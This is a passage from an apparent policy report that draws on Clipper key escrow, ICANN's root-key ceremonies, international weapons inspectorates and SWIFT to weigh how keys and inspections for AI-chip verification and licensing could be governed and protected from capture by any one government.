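NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, described the data that each chip sent with a call, and the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) set out how the police would obtain the two parts. A wiretap would have gone as follows:

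1. The chip encrypts the call with a temporary key. It also sends a copy of that temporary key, locked with the chip's own key and then again with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
2. An agency with legal authority for a wiretap records the call, removes the outer layer with the family key and reads the chip's serial number.
3. The agency sends both escrow agents a written request that names the investigators, the serial number, and the source and duration of the authority. A lawyer on the case assures the agents that the wiretap is valid.
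4. Each agent sends its part. A special device combines them, recovers the temporary key and decrypts the call.
5. When the authority expires, the device loses its ability to decrypt calls from that chip.

### Two agents under one president

The escrow agents were NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. NIST was a technical body with no criminal cases of its own. The Justice Department said it had chosen the two agents because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly. A slow agent could ruin an investigation. Splitting each key between the two agents protected against a dishonest clerk or a burglary at one site.

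It gave much less protection against an order from higher in the executive branch. The president appoints the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury and can dismiss either at will. The Attorney General had picked both agents, her department would monitor whether everyone followed the procedure, and in an FBI case one of its lawyers would usually vouch for the request. A judge would still have to approve most wiretaps, but the agents would act on the lawyer's assurance without checking with the court, so nobody outside the executive branch was in a position to notice if the assurance was false.

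Officials accepted that this was a weakness. NIST told the Senate that a working group was considering organisations outside the cabinet departments as alternative agents, but the programme faded before any took over. A court or a private trustee with one part of each key could have refused a request without risking dismissal by the president.

### Why hardly anyone bought it

In February 1994 the government approved Clipper as a voluntary federal standard. According to the Federal Register notice, 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal bodies were concerned that the government had asked for comments before announcing the escrow details. A member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free". NIST replied, correctly, that the standard was a technical one, but whether the chip was safe to use depended mostly on who had the keys.

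Cryptographers also objected that the encryption method was secret. The NSA let five outside experts examine it, and they reported no significant weakness, but nobody else could repeat their work. A store of spare keys to every phone would also attract spies. Because the scheme was voluntary, careful criminals could avoid it by using other encryption, so critics expected the government to make it compulsory later. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw in the design, which damaged confidence further.

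Foreign buyers had a simpler objection. If a bank in Frankfurt had bought a Clipper phone, two American agencies together could have decrypted its calls under American law, without any German official taking part. German police who wanted to listen to a German suspect would have had to ask Washington. The bank had no reason to accept this, because suppliers outside the US sold encryption with no escrow.

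The administration tried to make escrow more attractive through export law. In August 1995 NIST (1995) announced a workshop with industry to discuss easier export rules for software with key escrow. The offer resembled the one that now leads chip resellers to accept Nvidia's tracking, but few software companies accepted it. The Justice Department was the only large buyer of Clipper phones, and by 1996 the chip was effectively defunct.

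The market may not restrain an operator of AI chips in the same way. A bank could easily do without a Clipper phone, but a cloud company that refuses Nvidia's terms has few other places to buy comparable chips. Buyers could therefore accept a key arrangement they distrust, at least until Chinese or other suppliers catch up.

### The root key and its ceremony

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a short public file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .jp, and the servers responsible for each. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered an answer on the way, and each signature depends on the one above it, up to the root.

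Two organisations share the job of signing the root. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone with a working key that it replaces every quarter. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, holds the root key, which signs only the short list of valid working keys. Computers that check signatures keep a copy of the root key's public half, so all the other keys and signatures depend on the root key.

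PTI uses the root key at ceremonies about four times a year, and its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes the safeguards. The key sits inside a tamper-resistant device in a safe at one of two guarded sites, and the device never connects to a network. Verisign sends a file with its new working keys in advance. Staff confirm by phone or another separate route that the file is genuine, then carry it to the signing machine on removable media. At least seven people then have to cooperate.

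| Task | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Entering the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Opening the safes | Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs |
| Switching on the signing device | Three of seven crypto officers |
| Rebuilding the key that protects the backups | Five of seven recovery share holders |

The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community. Each site has its own seven officers, none of whom can be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Each officer keeps a metal key to a deposit box inside the safe, and the box contains a smartcard that helps switch on the device.

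The recovery share holders are needed only if the signing devices fail. Encrypted copies of the root key are stored at the sites, and the holders, who keep their shares at home or elsewhere, can together rebuild the key that decrypts them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each of them to prove once a year that they still have their share. (IANA is the name under which PTI publishes its work.)

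Each ceremony produces signatures for one quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days, and must take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. A ceremony on 12 November 2026 covered the first quarter of 2027. This schedule leaves weeks to fix a problem, such as a jammed safe or a cancelled flight, before anything on the internet stops working.

ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the scripts, so outsiders can follow every step. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also provides for external witnesses in the room. Staff review the logs after each ceremony, keep them on site for at least a year and then archive them for at least ten more. An accounting firm audits the operation every year, and IANA publishes the firm's report. PTI pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat paid theirs, but anyone can use the recordings and published signatures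 to recheck much of the work.

### The arithmetic of seven key holders

A quorum has to guard against two opposite failures. Corrupt holders may misuse the key, or absent holders may leave everyone else unable to use it. Suppose that each of seven holders is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A five-of-seven rule fails if five, six or all seven are corrupt. There are 21 ways to choose five people out of seven and seven ways to choose six, so:

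chance of misuse = 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.018%

Suppose instead that the holders are honest but each is unavailable with probability 0.1. Three absences are enough to block a five-of-seven rule, because only four holders remain. By the same calculation, the chance of three or more absences is about 2.6%. For a three-of-seven rule, the two figures are swapped.

| Rule | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse the key | Chance that absences block its use |
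|---|---|---|
| Both of two, as in Clipper | 1% | 19% |
| Three of seven | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| Four of seven | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Five of seven | 0.018% | 2.6% |

ICANN uses the lower quorum for routine signing, where a missed deadline would do the most harm, and the higher one for recovery, which can wait a little. One recovery holder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021, and his place stayed empty until 2022. Because recovery needs only five of the seven shares, ICANN could have lost one more and still been able to recover.

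PTI makes a calculation of this kind for the whole ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), an earlier edition of the practice statement, puts the chance of a corrupt group large enough to misuse the key below one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The crypto officers contribute less to that figure than one might expect. At a 5% rate, the chance that three or more of seven are corrupt is about 0.38%, or one in 266. The staff barriers reduce it to roughly one in 11 million, if there is one administrator and one witness:

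0.38% × (1 − 0.95²)² × 0.05² ≈ 0.000009%

But the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for ICANN or PTI. If their employer told them to cooperate, they would count as one barrier instead of four, and most of the calculated protection would disappear.

### When one government can compel five holders

All these figures assume the holders go wrong independently. Suppose five of the seven live in one country, whose law allows the government to order even honest holders to sign and to keep quiet about it. If there is a 10% chance that the government gives such an order, the chance of misuse is at least 10%, more than 500 times the 0.018% in the table. Adding more holders from the same country would not reduce that risk.

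Under a five-of-seven rule, any five holders can use the key and any three can block its use. To keep a single state from doing either, no state should be able to reach more than two holders. ICANN's recovery holders just meet this limit. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two from the United States and one each from New Zealand, Czechia, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago.

Alliances weaken the protection. The US, New Zealand, Czechia and Denmark together hold five of the seven shares. They are unlikely to conspire over domain names, but governments that already coordinate export controls might well act together on AI chips. For a chip key, applying the limit of two shares to a whole bloc would be safer.

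The location of the equipment matters even more. Both of ICANN's key sites are in the US, and so are the officers' smartcards. If the officers cannot attend and signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes that hold the cards, provided they film it. The cards' PIN would not stop them, because the key management policy, which is public, sets it to 11223344 for every card. A US court that wanted the root key used could therefore order ICANN to drill the boxes, and would not need to compel any of the officers.

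The practice statement allows PTI to disclose confidential information in response to legal process, and it lists private keys as confidential. This may just be standard commercial wording, since PTI adapted the document from a Verisign one. There is no public record of anyone trying to obtain the key this way.

These weaknesses are tolerable for the root key. The emergency route exists because an expired signature could cut off users around the world. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN, and the staff produced nine months of signatures at once. Misuse would also be risky, because a forged list of keys works only if the attacker can deliver it to the victims' computers, and any victim could save a copy as proof. A secret order to shut down a competitor's AI chips would be worth far more to an attacker than a forged list, so a chip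 operator could not safely rely on drilling as its backup plan.

### The end of US oversight and the request to cut off Russia

The US government used to supervise the running of the root through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which is part of the Commerce Department, like NIST and BIS. NTIA did this under a contract with ICANN, and Verisign needed NTIA's approval for every change to the root zone.

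NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) records how that arrangement ended. ICANN and Verisign ran a parallel system for 90 days to show that they could manage without the agency. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and on 20 October NTIA released Verisign from the duty to ask for its permission. Opponents in Congress had warned that authoritarian governments would gain influence over the internet. Four states sued, but a federal court in Texas refused to block the change (Strickling, 2016, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*). New bylaws gave groups of internet companies, governments and users the power to reject ICANN's budget or remove its board.

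ICANN remained subject to American law and American courts. Shortly before the handover, victims of terrorism asked a US appeals court to let them seize Iran's country domain to satisfy their judgments against Iran. The court ruled for ICANN, partly because a seizure would have harmed others who relied on the system.

SpaceDaily reported in November 2025 that some proposals for a UN review would take control of internet addresses away from ICANN. ICANN's head, Kurtis Lindqvist, said most of the countries ICANN had met, including some former sceptics, thought the current model worked.

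ICANN faced its best-known test in 2022, when the Ukrainian digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked it for sanctions against Russia four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space*, Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, arrange for the security certificates of sites that used them to be cancelled, and shut down root servers in Russia.

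ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request to remove Russian internet domains. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". For country domains, ICANN mostly validates requests from authorised parties in the country concerned. In his letter, quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022), Marby wrote that the agreed policies "do not provide for ICANN to take unilateral action".

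The key holders had no part in this decision. To remove .ru, PTI and Verisign would have edited the root zone, and Verisign would have signed the change with its working key. No key holder would have had to attend a ceremony, and none could have stopped the change. The Russian domains were protected by a rule that gave ICANN almost no discretion, and by ICANN's willingness to follow it when much of the world sympathised with Ukraine. The case did not test what ICANN would do if the US government, which has legal power over it, made the same demand.

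### Threshold signatures for chip keys

A chip operator could divide a key more thoroughly than ICANN does. Each signing device contains the whole root key, and the officers only unlock it. The recovery shares use secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, each holder receives one point on a line, and the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but one point leaves every height possible. For a five-of-seven rule, seven holders each receive a point on a curve that takes five points to determine. But whoever runs the machine that combines the points briefly has the entire secret.

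With a threshold signature, the whole key never exists in one place. Each holder uses their own share to compute a partial signature, and anyone can combine enough of these into a complete one. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one such scheme, FROST, in 2024. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so a chip can check it the same way however many people took part. Seven organisations could each keep a share in their own country, on their own equipment, so nobody could get the whole key by raiding a single building.

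The holders can also replace their shares without changing the public key. This would help with the licensing circuit described earlier, whose public key is fixed in the silicon. A treaty could move a share from one country to another while existing chips kept working. But the old holders would have to destroy their shares, because five who secretly kept theirs could still sign.

ICANN solves this problem by changing the key. On 11 October 2026 it switched to a new root key, 21 months after publishing the public half so that software could be set to accept it. Branscombe (2026) expected in *Key change* that most people would never notice. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went to plan, although ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a plan to change the key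 about every three years. If chips could accept a new public key in the same way, their operator would be much easier to replace.

### Public lists and contested decisions

ICANN's ceremony works well because the officers have almost nothing to decide. They know months ahead what they will sign and when, and everyone can see the result. Some of the work of chip verification is similar. Officers could sign a public list of approved landmark servers and their locations in the same way, and outsiders could then notice if a server registered in Singapore was really in Shenzhen. The certificates that identify genuine chips could be signed the same way, and signed rule updates for AI chips could also follow a published timetable.

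Decisions about individual customers are harder to leave to key holders. Suppose 10,000 chips in Johor stop answering location checks. The owner blames a damaged cable, an investigator suspects smuggling, and much of the evidence is confidential. Seven key holders could study the case themselves, but then governments would want holders who vote their way. The holders could instead sign whatever the investigator recommends, as Clipper's agents would have relied on a lawyer's assurance. It would be better for a separate tribunal to hear the owner and publish a ruling. The holders would then check only that the ruling exists, so the choice of judges would matter more than the choice of key holders.

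The quorum works differently for a chip that needs regular licences, because the chip stops when too few holders sign. Under a five-of-seven rule for renewals, any three holders can stop it by refusing. With the 10% corruption rate used above, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 2.6% rather than 0.018%. A three-of-seven rule lowers that chance to 0.018%, but it also lets three corrupt holders keep a smuggler's chips running.

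The operator could avoid this trade-off by letting chips run until five holders sign an order to stop, but a smuggler could then keep the chips offline so that the order never arrived. Designers proposed expiring licences for this reason. Signing licences a quarter in advance, as ICANN does with its working keys, would protect honest owners from a missed meeting or a sudden political demand, but it would also give a smuggler up to three months of computing before the chips stopped.

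## International inspectors: the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies and the UN mission in Iraq

If 10,000 chips stop responding, someone has to visit the site, question the owner and report back, because a quorum of key holders cannot find out what happened. Governments that distrust each other have often given such work to an international inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks nuclear material. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) disarmed Iraq in the 1990s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has overseen the destruction of chemical arsenals since 1997. Several proposals for governing AI take the IAEA as their model. UNSCOM and the OPCW are at least as instructive, because the United States reportedly used UNSCOM as cover for espionage and pushed out the head of the OPCW.

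### The nuclear agency's board, staff and budget

A 35-seat Board of Governors runs the IAEA. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. In practice it designates 13, and the US, Russia and China have kept their seats this way for decades. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms, so most countries rotate. No country has a veto, and a simple majority of the Board is enough to find that a country has broken its obligations.

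The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and the Director General hires the staff. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from a government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The Statute has no procedure for dismissing a Director General early. The OPCW's treaty also lacked one, and this had serious consequences.

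Member states pay according to a scale modelled on the UN's, and the US share is about a quarter of the regular budget. A state that stops paying loses its vote only when it owes two years' contributions. A large contributor could therefore withhold its money for more than a year and still vote on the budget, the next Director General and every finding.

Like the Atomic Energy Commission before Congress split it, the IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks it. Splitting the IAEA would be riskier, because many developing countries value it mainly for its technical help and might be less willing to admit inspectors without that help.

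### What inspectors could not see in Iraq

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material and sites, and inspectors visit regularly to check the declaration. If they suspect undeclared activity elsewhere, the agency can ask for a special inspection, but it can't force the country to accept one. North Korea refused one in 1993, according to the Washington Institute.

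Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for about a decade while appearing to comply with its safeguards agreement. Part of the programme was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were already visiting. Jacques Baute (2004) argues in *Timeline Iraq* that governments had assumed states would keep their promises, and so had asked the agency to verify only what each state declared. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office and had a reason to spread the blame, but the rules did limit inspectors to checking declarations.

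After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights. They could go anywhere without notice, interview anyone, and swab surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment. They uncovered most of Iraq's nuclear programme within a few years. The Council had allowed 45 days to destroy or remove it, but the work lasted until early 1994.

The agency then sought a milder version of these rights everywhere. Under the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, a state declares more of its nuclear activities and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. Each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

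A chip register has the weakness that Iraq exploited, because inspectors who could visit only registered sites would miss any server that its owner had kept off the list. They would need the right to inspect unregistered sites, and outside information, such as sales records, satellite images or electricity use, to know where to look.

### From an inspector's finding to a penalty

The Statute separates the people who inspect from those who punish:

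1. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether the country has broken its obligations and, if so, calls on it to correct the breach.
3. The Board reports the breach to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the country does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's own assistance and ask for its equipment back.
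5. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

An inspector therefore cannot punish a country, and neither can a Director General who dislikes its government. This arrangement also delays action. The Board learned in 2003 that Iran had hidden enrichment work for years, but did not report the case to the Security Council until February 2006.

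### Iran: a finding, two wars and a closed door

Iran had restricted the agency's access well before its nuclear sites were bombed. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as safeguards agreements allow. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, largely because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the US bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

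Inspectors have not entered Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which it should normally check every month. With further enrichment, that could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency also does not know the exact location of the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran disclosed just before the 2025 strikes. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

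*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Francois Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran that quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. At the IAEA Board's meeting on 19 November, the US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

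Iran replies that nobody can expect routine inspections of a country under attack. Its envoy said that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring was blaming the victim, according to the state television report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). The argument has some force, because one of the governments demanding access also bombed Iran. But inspectors say they are ready to return, and Iran has not provided a written account of the uranium either.

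Iranian officials have also accused Grossi of bias, saying that his reports gave Israel a pretext. The Board's finding did come a day before the attack, but the questions about undeclared sites were years old. Within days of the first strikes, Grossi also said publicly that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, which a director working for Israel or the US would be very unlikely to say.

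Grossi does have a more ordinary conflict of interest. In November 2025 Argentina nominated him for UN secretary-general, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. While handling the Iran case he therefore needed the goodwill of the US, which had bombed Iran, and of Russia and China, which had voted against the Board's finding. A chip inspectorate could bar its head from seeking another international post until a few years after leaving.

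Iran's concern about confidentiality is easier to support. It complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The agency recorded the complaint in a confidential report, which Associated Press had seen by the day it went to member states. A government that expects air strikes has a reason not to tell such an agency where a plant is. The owner of a large data centre could have the same worry in wartime, because an attacker could use a register of chip locations as a list of targets.

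### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and hidden antennas

The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It quickly needed missile engineers and weapons biologists, most of whom worked for governments. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and continued to pay, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged in its plan for UNSCOM's successor.

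Governments also lent UNSCOM intelligence equipment. Iraqi security units kept moving evidence just ahead of the inspectors, so UNSCOM began listening to the units' radios. Its leaders knew about the operation, but Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999) reports that the US passed on only the material relevant to disarmament. The same Iraqi units guarded Saddam Hussein, and press reports in January 1999 suggested that the intercepts had helped the US choose targets for its air strikes the previous month.

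Accounts differ on who controlled the eavesdropping. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said that UNSCOM ran it until the US took over in April 1998, with the approval of UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler. By July the US could listen remotely, according to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum. Rolf Ekeus, Butler's predecessor, insisted that UN inspectors had run and controlled the programme.

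In March 1999 the Washington Post revealed a separate operation, in which American intelligence used UNSCOM's camera system to spy on the Iraqi army. Both chairmen denied knowing about it. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and for three years its inspectors collected the tapes in person. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links, and placed some stations near important junctions. The links carried ordinary military traffic, which was useless to UNSCOM but valuable to American war planners.

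The CIA told Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, but not Butler or Ekeus. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, repeatedly clashed with the chief engineer, who told the commission little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Gellman doesn't establish that the clashes were why, but a government that lends staff to an inspectorate can recall those who ask questions.

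Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. But UNSCOM staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic whenever American spy planes flew over. US spokesmen declined to repeat the government's earlier denial that it had placed agents on UN teams.

American officials had considered how discovery could damage arms control, but thought it unlikely that anyone would find out. Iraq had already stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, so the revelations did not cause the loss of access. But they supported Iraq's long-standing claim that UNSCOM was a front for spies and made it much harder to send the commission back.

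In chip verification, a landmark server could be misused as the relay station was. If one government's contractors supplied and serviced the servers, they could add equipment unrelated to timing replies. An inspectorate that received only a filtered copy of the data, as UNSCOM did from the eavesdropping, could not tell what had been left out. The inspectorate should collect the raw timings itself and let engineers from several countries open the servers.

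### How UNMOVIC was different

The Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to suggest how monitoring could resume. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Even so, the panel wanted the inspectorate to have a clear UN identity, independent funding, fewer staff on loan and equipment it bought itself. In December 1999 the Council voted 11 to 0 to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining.

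| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly UN employees; free experts only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Salaries | Mostly paid by home governments | Paid by the UN |
| Intelligence | US agencies kept some of what they collected under UNSCOM's cover | Governments could give information to the chairman or one office, but got none in return |
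| Access to files | No single rule | Central database, open to staff according to what they needed to know |

UNMOVIC's money came from a small share of Iraq's oil export revenue, which the UN controlled under a humanitarian programme (UNMOVIC, 2002). From 1996, UNSCOM had also drawn on oil revenue, but governments still paid most of its people. UNMOVIC's arrangement resembled the central fund that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat. The inspected party bore the cost but could not choose the inspectors, and no other government could threaten to stop their pay.

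The reforms had drawbacks. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs. The ban on sharing information in return could also lead intelligence agencies to share less. The Council on Foreign Relations describes UNMOVIC as initially weaker than UNSCOM.

Iraq first admitted UNMOVIC in November 2002, under threat of war. In about three and a half months its inspectors found no significant stocks of banned weapons. The IAEA, which carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Both agencies asked for more time. The US and its allies invaded on 20 March. A CIA-appointed team, whose last leader was the former UNSCOM deputy Charles Duelfer, then searched Iraq for more than a year and found no stockpiles.

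Baute credits the IAEA's accuracy partly to its membership, then 137 states, which kept it at a distance from any single government's agenda. National analysts faced more pressure to agree with their leaders. The reformed inspectorate reached the right conclusion independently of Washington, but nothing obliged Washington to act on it.

### Removing the head of the OPCW

Any OPCW member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-state Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state had used this power by 2025. The OPCW's routine work is checking declared sites, and the credibility of that work depends on a Director-General who does not fear the members.

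José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the chemical weapons agency's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the Conference, in which all member states sit, renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. According to *Judgment No. 2232*, a 2003 ruling by the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes, the US asked Bustani to resign in February 2002, complaining of poor financial management, secrecy and low morale. When he refused, the US forced two votes.

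| | Executive Council, 21 March 2002 | Conference, 22 April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Call on Bustani to resign | Dismiss him at once |
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of votes for or against |
| Share that counted | 17 of 41, or 41% | 48 of 55, or 87% |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The dismissal passed because the Conference, unlike the Council, ignored abstentions when calculating the majority. Fewer than half of the participating states supported it, so it would have failed under the Council's rule, where an abstention had the same effect as a vote for Bustani. Many governments apparently didn't want to endorse the removal or to be seen opposing it.

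The US contributed 22% of the budget, and Bustani told the tribunal that the US had threatened to withhold the money if he stayed. The tribunal did not rule on that claim, but wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at America's insistent request. Without the money, the organisation's other members would have had to cut inspections or pay more themselves.

Bustani has said that he was really dismissed for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. The US maintained that he was a bad manager. The tribunal found the dismissal unlawful whichever account was true, because the Conference had given only vague reasons and Bustani had had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. The judges reasoned that if members could dismiss a chief whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to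 pressures and to political change".

On 16 July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote, the Administrative Tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary until May 2005, €50,000 for the harm done to him and €5,000 in costs. By then the invasion of Iraq was over and his successor had been in office for about a year. Bustani did not ask for his job back. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the US paid only its share as a contributor. Every other chief inspector had also seen how a dismissal could be arranged.

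The same tactic did not work at the IAEA. In 2005 the US opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General who had contradicted its claims about Iraq. Other governments refused to join in, and the US dropped its objection. The IAEA's rules on its chief's independence were no stronger than the OPCW's, so it was the other members who protected ElBaradei.

A chip inspectorate could write stronger rules. It could appoint its chief for a single long term, so that nobody could bargain over renewal. It could allow dismissal only for stated misconduct, after a hearing and a two-thirds vote of all members. It could also keep a year's budget in reserve. A member that stopped paying should lose its vote within months, rather than after two years.

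### Penalties that take effect unless someone stops them

*UN Resolution 1284*, reprinted by the Arms Control Association, created UNMOVIC and also linked sanctions to inspection. If Iraq cooperated, the Security Council intended to suspend most trade sanctions on Iraq for 120 days at a time. If the head of UNMOVIC or the IAEA then reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise.

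The last condition reversed the usual effect of the veto by letting one permanent member block a decision to keep sanctions suspended, rather than block the sanctions themselves. One inspector's report, backed by one permanent member, would have been enough to restore sanctions on a whole country. Anyone who could dismiss or frighten that inspector would have had great influence over the result. The clause was never used because the Council never suspended the sanctions.

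Britain, France and Germany used a similar rule against Iran in 2025. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to continue the relief. The three governments complained on 28 August, a vote to continue the relief failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid but could not veto it. The rule avoided the usual deadlock, but using it set back inspections. In the autumn, Iran abandoned an agreement it had made with the IAEA in early September on steps towards resuming visits.

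An expiring chip licence also penalises the owner by default, but without an inspector's report or five days for a council to consider the penalty. Renewing licences automatically unless a tribunal had published a ruling against the owner would restore some separation between inspection and punishment.

### Where inspectors and chips differ

Inspectors stay for a few hours or days and see only what is there at the time. A chip could respond to a landmark server every hour, which would make it much harder to keep equipment elsewhere and bring it back for a visit. But the server could not detect a decoy in the next building or a technician who seemed afraid to talk. A chip system would therefore still need visits, along with rules on hiring and secondment.

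Continuous checking also produces far more information than visits do. The American agents in Iraq had to build antennas at particular sites, where an Iraqi technician might have found one. Someone with access to a chip operator's central records could follow every registered data centre from a desk, and engineers who opened the landmark servers would find no sign of it. The operator would need to delete old records and log every search by its staff, and auditors from several countries would need to read the log.

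Chip controls could also be abused much faster. The US needed about two months and two recorded votes to remove Bustani, so other governments at least had time to object, but a captured chief who held a chip's licensing key could switch off a competitor's data centre in minutes. A tribunal that took 15 months to rule would be little help to a cloud company whose customers had left in the first week. Emergency appeals would have to be decided within hours or days, and the chips would have to keep running in the meantime.

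The biggest difference is that losing contact can eventually shut down the hardware under chip licensing. When Iran closed its sites, the IAEA lost information, but no reactor stopped because of it. Diplomats have argued for well over a year about whether Iran is hiding something or cannot safely admit inspectors. If the sites had been data centres with licensed chips, the chips would have stopped when their licences ran out, whichever side was right. An inspector could bring an emergency licence on a memory stick, but only if the owner let them in.

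## SWIFT: a shared payment network turned into a means of enforcement

Governments have already used a shared technical service, SWIFT, to watch its users and to shut some of them out, though it was designed for neither purpose. SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) carries the messages in which banks instruct each other to make payments. It doesn't move the money, but a bank that can't exchange these messages will struggle to pay anyone abroad. Since 2001 the US Treasury has searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and since 2012 SWIFT has disconnected Iranian and Russian banks.

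### A cooperative that banks could not avoid

A group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973 to avoid depending on a single operator (Farrell and Newman, 2019, *Weaponized Interdependence*). The New York bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors worried about having to rely on it. The founders put SWIFT's headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, because each bank that joined gave the others another reason to stay. In 1997 the European Commission concluded that SWIFT had a monopoly on international payment messages and had to open its network more widely.

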